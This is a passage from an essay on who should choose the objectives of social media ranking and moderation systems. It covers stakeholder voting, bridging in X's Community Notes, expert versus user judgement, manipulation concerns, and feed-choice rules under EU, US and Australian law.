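"Remove insults" gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, "allow every use" gets 6 and "remove every use" gets 2. The compromise, "remove insults", wins, although three of the five voters put "allow every use" first. Without the option "remove every use", "allow every use" would have won by three points to two. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore change the result even if every voter's preferences stay the same. This is one good reason to accept the argument of *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm.

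The participants in the food project also said how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Three staff members shared the 46% and eight people from recipient organisations shared the 24%, so each staff member had about five times as much influence as each person from a recipient organisation. Nearly everyone, including the donors, thought donors should have the least say, because they aren't involved after they hand over the food.

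The researchers tested the combined algorithm in a simulation using 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% when staff had decided. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% rather than 18.3%, and the median trip was slightly shorter. So the algorithm did better than the staff on both aims. It isn't clear that voting was the reason, because the researchers didn't compare the algorithm with one that engineers had written for the same purpose.

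Participants generally thought the process was fair, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. She also couldn't tell whether other people had put as much thought into their models as she had. The people who ate the food had no models, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought those people knew too little about the process. Employees of the recipient organisations represented their interests instead.

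The participants also all wanted food to reach people in need, and mostly disagreed about how to balance this against other aims. People who argue over a slur or a political post often disagree about the aim itself, and Lee and colleagues say their method still needs testing on polarised groups. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes similar voting for AI systems built from models that different groups contribute, but doesn't implement it.

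### Favouring what opposed groups both approve

Bridging selects items that people who usually disagree can all approve of. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, gives a simple version that ranks each item by its lowest approval rate in any group. Suppose 95% of one group and 30% of another approve of post A, while 60% and 55% approve of post B. If the groups are the same size, A has the higher average, 62.5% against 57.5%. This version ranks B first because its lowest approval rate is 55%, compared with 30% for A.

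The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. X doesn't ask raters about their politics. It works out who tends to disagree with whom from the ratings themselves, using this formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the pattern and the note's helpfulness stays low, but if both sides like it, their viewpoints can't explain the ratings, so its helpfulness goes up. X's main scoring model generally requires a helpfulness of at least 0.40, on a scale where raters give 0, 0.5 or 1. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the method, reports a survey in which people of different political affiliations found notes chosen this way more helpful than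 notes chosen without bridging.

This caution limits and delays publication. X publishes only about one note in ten, and published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). The formula treats each note as if it had about nine extra ratings of zero. If a note has nine real ratings, they therefore have to average about 0.80 above what the rest of the formula predicts, while 50 ratings have to average only 0.47 above it. Many notes that both sides like never get enough ratings to be published.

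Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes X published earlier. The proposal also adds some safeguards. In a test on past data, it added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 X had published. Raters to whom X had shown notes at random judged the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had chosen. But the change would make manipulation easier, since five established accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%.

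Bridging also depends on which disagreements the system can represent. X gives each rater a single number for viewpoint, which mostly separates left from right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found another divide, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as public health agencies. They looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement across this second divide, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. The researchers acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, a system with one number for viewpoint can't detect when a note has won agreement across the other divide.

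People with intellectual disabilities presumably have views across the political spectrum. A joke that uses a slur against them could therefore amuse people on the left and the right and count as common ground, even if everyone in the targeted group objected.

The developer could instead make the targeted group one of the groups whose approval counts. In the example with ten raters, all three people from that group would want the comment removed and the other seven would want it left up. Nobody in one of the groups would approve of either option, so bridging couldn't choose between them. Bridging works better for feeds, where it can pick from thousands of posts and has slightly reduced polarisation in live tests. In a dispute with only two possible answers, the default applies, which on Community Notes is to show no note. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper named after the feature, makes the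 related criticism that bridging may neglect claims that people can check but still dispute.

Raters may also respond to the system in ways that weaken it. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), ratings become more polarised after X displays a note, and low ratings from people with opposing views help make some notes disappear again. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that rewarding contributors for matching the eventual consensus encourages them to conform, although bridging depends on their honest opinions.

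### One user, one community or everyone

People don't always need a shared answer, because personal settings can let one user hide every comment that contains the slur while another sees them all. This works well for matters of taste, such as swearing or football. But each user's settings change only that user's feed, so a boy with Down's syndrome who hides the slur still goes to school with children who see it in theirs and may repeat it to him.

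A community can set a rule for all its members. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *Content Moderation*, a draft book chapter, explains that smaller platforms are often easier to moderate because their users disagree less about what the platform is for. Reddit gets some of this advantage by letting volunteer moderators run each forum, subject to basic rules that apply across the site. A support forum for disabled people could ban the slur, while a forum on the history of medicine could allow it in quotations.

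Even a plain average can protect a minority when most of the raters belong to it. If seven of the ten raters belonged to the targeted group and gave the comment a 5, the mean would be 3.8 and the comment would come down. But the members of another forum may enjoy mocking disabled people, and they can agree completely because the people they mock aren't there to vote.

Only a platform-wide rule can stop that forum, but such a rule also binds the largest number of people who disagree with it. The technology writer Mike Masnick, quoted in the chapter, thinks moderation on a large scale is "impossible to do well" because it will always frustrate a great many people. The best response is to keep platform-wide rules few and use them for harms to people who had no part in the community's choice.

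Small groups can also do badly under a general rule even when no one opposes them. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. Greek notes seem to have failed mainly because too few people rated them, so X could help more by recruiting Greek-speaking raters than by changing the formula.

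A panel can also make decisions for everyone, but it may not represent them. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the board was not designed to be democratically representative. Its members include former political leaders and legal experts, who may judge a case well but differ in many ways from the people the case affects.

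### Experts and affected users

The best argument for deferring to experts is that many disputes depend on facts that the people affected can't see. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may ask for more diet videos, while a doctor who has treated hundreds of patients may know that such videos often cause relapses. The doctor can be wrong, but other doctors can check the claim against evidence. One person's experience doesn't show how a video affects most people who watch it.

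Affected users have the stronger case when the harm lies in how people experience something. If a word makes people with intellectual disabilities afraid, a linguist can't disprove their fear by showing that the speaker meant no insult. The history of the term "mental retardation" also counts against leaving such judgements to professionals. Doctors once used it as a diagnosis, and it stayed in US federal law until Rosa's Law removed it in 2010, after years of campaigning by disability rights groups. A few decades earlier, a panel of experts might well have called it a neutral technical term.

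*Beyond Bias Detection* gives some evidence that ordinary people's judgements are consistent enough to build rules on. Its 110 participants assessed 13 systems that help governments make decisions, and they applied their ideas of fairness consistently while adjusting to the details of each case. But they didn't always treat the biases they noticed as priorities, so when users report a bias, developers should also ask them how much it matters compared with other problems.

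One way to combine the two kinds of judgement is to give more weight to raters who have proved reliable. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes this for X. Under its method, an expert who spots a flaw that most raters miss would gain influence once later ratings agreed with theirs. This could work for a false medical claim, because evidence may persuade other raters. It offers little to people who object to a slur if the majority never agrees with them.

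Affected people may also choose to defer to experts. Participants in the food project gave the charity's staff the most votes because the staff knew the whole operation. That choice justifies expert influence better than an engineer's assumption that experts know best, although the staff helped set the weights and the people who ate the food did not.

An experienced moderator can usually tell whether a comment uses the slur as an insult. People with intellectual disabilities can better explain how its other uses affect them, and a forum has good reason to follow their view when everyone else would lose only the use of a word. But the forum should ask more than one of them, because a total ban would also delete the comment by the man whose schoolmates called him that.

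## Who has the right and the power to put an objective into use?

A forum can decide whose view of a slur to follow, but the resulting rule has no effect until someone who controls the software installs it. On a small forum, that person may be the moderator who wrote the rule. On Facebook or X, an objective written by a political scientist reaches people's feeds only if the company adopts it, a law requires it, or users find a way to install it themselves.

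Having the power to put an objective into use doesn't make it right to do so. Whether it is right is most doubtful when the objective is meant to change how people feel about politics.

### Is it manipulation to rank posts for their effect on attitudes?

Suppose a platform ranks posts to make its users feel warmer towards the other party. It only changes which posts they see, without giving them any argument for feeling that way, and most of them may not notice, as in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X. Many people would call this manipulation, which roughly means influencing someone by bypassing their own judgement. If it is, a well-meaning professor who does it is manipulating people just as much as an advertiser would be.

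The same tool would work for other aims. Piccardi and colleagues also made people colder towards the other party by adding hostile posts to their feeds. An objective written as a prompt is especially easy to redirect. If a ranker demotes "hostility towards the other party's supporters", someone in charge can change those words to "hostility towards the government" without retraining anything. A platform's owner could demote critics of the company in the same way.

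The effects on feelings in live experiments have been small. This is some reassurance about persuasion but not about suppression, because a journalist whose posts drop to the bottom of the feed loses readers whether or not anyone's opinion changes.

### Existing feeds already change attitudes

One reply is that feeds already influence people. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's own algorithm moved users towards more conservative opinions. Once a company knows that the weight its feed gives to replies makes people angrier, keeping that weight is also a decision about how they feel.

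This shows that leaving the ranking alone isn't automatically blameless, but it doesn't show that a platform has the right to try to change people's attitudes. A company that discovers its formula stirs up anger can remove the cause, for instance by giving replies less weight. Adding a term to the formula to make people like the other party goes further, because the company is choosing a feeling and steering users towards it.

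A platform might demote insults because its users say they don't enjoy them, which it can check by asking them. Users might then also feel warmer towards their political opponents. If the platform uses the same ranker in order to produce that warmth, it needs a reason why people ought to feel it, and some will have thought about it and disagree. For example, a gay man may have good reasons to feel cold towards supporters of a party that wants to annul his marriage.

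### Can disclosure or a right to refuse answer the objection?

A platform could announce what its objective is for, but the announcement would be useful only if it included the objective's weight as well as its wording. A dated public record of changes would make it harder for anyone to replace the prompt without notice.

Disclosure removes the secrecy but solves only part of the problem. A user who knows that a platform demotes hostile posts still can't tell which ones they missed. Disclosure also doesn't restrain people who are willing to act openly, such as a government that announces it will demote its critics.

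Letting users refuse is a better answer. Someone who knowingly picks a feed that may soften their view of the other party is using a tool on themselves, much as people buy smaller plates to eat less. This does not seem to wrong anyone.

A right to refuse an objective means much less when the objective is on by default, because people tend to keep default settings. Suppose an objective lowers animosity by 2 points in everyone who has it, and 5% of users change the default. Average animosity across the platform then falls by 1.9 points if the objective is on by default, but by only 0.1 if it is off. So asking people first gives much clearer consent but loses most of the benefit. The real loss could be even larger, because people who ask for a calmer feed may not be very hostile to begin with.

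Refusing an objective also protects people only as readers. If the default objective rates a campaigner's angry posts poorly, she loses readers among people who keep it, whatever she chooses for her own feed. She has no right to a particular place in strangers' feeds, and every ranking puts somebody last. But she can reasonably ask to see the rule and for a way to challenge her rating.

These replies justify offering such an objective to people who ask for it, but not a hidden default aimed at political attitudes. An announced default that users can easily turn off falls in between, and whether it is acceptable depends a good deal on who chose it and how.

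### When taking part changes nothing

A platform can try to make its decision more acceptable by inviting users or experts to take part. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which people's involvement makes a system look legitimate without giving them any power over it.

"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" distinguishes three kinds of participation. Participation as work includes labelling data, as the raters behind Perspective API did. In participation as consultation, designers ask for people's views at certain points and then decide what to do with them, as Instagram does with outside experts. Participation as justice involves a lasting relationship in which the people affected share in the decisions and the benefits.

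One way to tell whether participants had power is to ask if the outcome would have changed had they said the opposite. Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its policies. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted on a set of changes that included ending these votes, and nearly nine in ten rejected it. The result would have bound the company only if 30% of its users, or about 300 million people, had voted, and Facebook went ahead with the changes.

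The models that people built for the food charity do better on this test, at least in simulation, because food would have gone to different places if those people's opinions had been different.

In September 2026, the Australian government released a draft online safety law and asked for comments. According to the consultation's web page, *Exposure Draft—Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, people had until 22 September to send in at most five pages. The government said it might publish a summary of the comments but not the comments themselves, so outsiders can't compare what people asked for with what the government changed.

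The bill did change before it passed. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the Labor government got it through the Senate only after compromising with the Greens, who won users the right to sue platforms for damages. The Greens could withhold their votes, which gave them leverage that someone who sent in a five-page submission didn't have.

Consultation can still be worthwhile, because participants may know things that the decision-makers don't, as the experts on the war in Tigray did. But organisers should tell participants beforehand which decisions are still open, and afterwards what they did with each proposal and why. Otherwise people can't judge whether taking part is worth their time, and the organisers can claim support that nobody gave.

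### Ways to get an objective into people's feeds

An outside objective can reach users through several routes, which give non-specialists different amounts of power.

| Route | Who can block it | What a non-specialist gets |
|---|---|---|
| The platform adopts the objective | The company | A voice |
| An open protocol lets anyone publish a feed | Each user, for their own feed | The final decision for authors of feeds, a choice among options for other users |
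| A browser extension re-ranks the feed | The company, if it changes its pages | The final decision, but only over posts the platform sends to a desktop browser |
| A law requires a choice of feeds | Legislators and regulators | A choice among options |
| Officials settle a lawsuit with the company | The company and the officials | At most a voice, through the officials |

An objective would reach by far the most people if a platform adopted it, but the company could reverse that decision at any time. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a design change is unlikely to last if it loses the platform too much advertising. Consistent with this, Facebook cancelled its demotion of posts that users had judged "bad for the world". *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta and other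 companies often say people claim to want a feed without an algorithm but then use it less. Lower use matters a great deal to a company that sells advertising, but it doesn't show that users are worse off.

Cheng and colleagues list other ways to pay for a platform, including public funding, donations, subscriptions and ownership by its members. Member ownership could give users the final decision on the objective, because they would control the company that sets it. They also propose a daily ballot in which users vote on temporary priorities for the feed, such as more local news. On a platform that its users don't own, the ballot would probably let them choose only among options the company had approved.

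Open protocols let people put an objective into use without a company's permission. These protocols are shared technical rules that let software from different organisations exchange posts, so one organisation can run the network while another ranks the feed. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, suggests that a news organisation could run a feed of verified reporting and a university could run a feed of research. Bluesky already works this way. A political scientist can publish a feed there with any objective she likes, but she has to persuade people to use it.

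This largely answers the manipulation objection, as long as the feed's author is honest about its purpose. But the objective still doesn't reach people who never look for a new feed, and even those who choose one such as MySky may keep its default settings. And most people use platforms that don't let outsiders publish feeds.

Browser extensions do work on those platforms, but they depend on how each company builds its pages. If X changes how its site loads posts, an extension may stop working until its developers fix it. Extensions have been very useful for research, but they are a fragile way to give millions of people a different feed.

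### A feed without profiling in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests or behaviour, from their personal data.

The Act doesn't require this version to be the default, or to be chronological. A platform could comply by showing everyone the most popular posts in the country. Selecting those posts requires no profile of the user, but they might be just as angry as the posts in a personalised feed. Users can leave the personalised feed, but the company still chooses the objective of the feed they switch to.

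The Act also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks to society. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), risks to democracy, elections, media freedom and fundamental rights are central to the European law. An objective that reduces political hostility could therefore help a platform meet its duties, but the platform would normally choose the remedy itself. A social scientist with evidence that an objective works can offer that evidence to regulators, but can't make a platform adopt the objective.

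### Meta's settlement with US states

In the United States, the main recent change came through the courts. In August 2026 Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and some US territories, which had claimed that its platforms were addictive and dangerous to children (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). Meta also reached a separate agreement with Texas. Together, the two agreements require numerous changes to Facebook and Instagram and could cost Meta about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank (*Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

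So outsiders can force a very large company to change its products when they have a strong legal claim and can impose a large enough cost. But the claims were about addiction, harm to minors and deception, which are much narrower grounds than a general right to choose what a feed maximises. Lawyers for the states and the company negotiated the terms, and parents and teenagers could influence those terms only through the lawyers.

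A US law that imposed a particular political objective would probably fail in court. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects a platform's selection of posts according to its own standards, and that a government can't interfere just to get a better balance of views. This makes it harder for a government to take over the ranking, but it also protects an owner who wants the ranking to favour one political side. The Court left open how far the protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, so a feed that follows a written codebook may have a stronger claim to protection than one that only maximises clicks.

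### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia's Parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026. In *My feed, My Way*, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells say platforms will have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. One option includes personalised recommendations, and the other shows posts from the friends and creators the user follows. This plan is narrower than the move to chronological feeds that people often describe. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the second option determines which accounts supply the posts but not their order. A platform could still rank them by predicted replies.

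The default matters because a platform with a Following tab may return people to recommendations whenever they reopen the app, whereas a default is supposed to last. Someone still has to decide what happens to people who ignore the notification, and because defaults tend to stick, this decision may affect more users than the choice itself. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off unless a user asked for them.

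The new feed option isn't in force yet. GeekRadar reports that the broader duty has a 12-month transition and that the law lets the minister decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. It also reports that the government is consulting on those rules. A company that breaches the duty could face a penalty of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

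The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to write such rules. It defined a recommender feature as one that selects material using any information the service has associated with a user's account. Read literally, this covers a Following feed, because the list of accounts a person follows is such information. The draft also treated every recommender feature as having "negative behavioural impacts", which would put the government's alternative in the same class as the feed it is meant to replace. Definitions in legislation need to be tested on ordinary cases, as do those in the codebook for antidemocratic attitudes.

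The opposition Liberal Party of Australia makes a version of the manipulation objection in *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*. The party says the draft would give politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech and leave too much power with the communications minister. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the plan is about "giving people control", not the government.

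On the choice of feed, Albanese has the better argument, because a minister can't do much to promote a political view by letting people see the accounts they already follow. The opposition's worry is more convincing about another power in the draft, which let the minister add to the list of seriously harmful material from which services must protect everyone. The minister had to seek and consider advice from the eSafety Commissioner, the independent regulator, but didn't have to follow it. The minister could decide which feed controls platforms must offer without even seeking this advice.

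The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), a government summary of the case for the law, acknowledges that cautious services might moderate more strictly than the government intended. It also lists moving the burden of safety from users to companies as a benefit of the reforms. The feed option partly does the reverse, since it leaves each user to decide whether the recommendations are bad for them.

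The law could eventually give users more than a choice between two feeds. The draft let the minister require any tool that lets users manage how a service's design features work for them, and specify how much control the tool gives. Read broadly, this might cover a slider for how much replies count in the ranking, or a setting for choosing a feed ranked by a university. The ADM+S Centre calls an off switch for personalised recommendations "a sensible start" and points to networks that let outsiders do the ranking. If the minister required large platforms to accept outside rankers, a social scientist could offer an objective to a platform's users without the company's approval, and the users would decide whether to adopt it.
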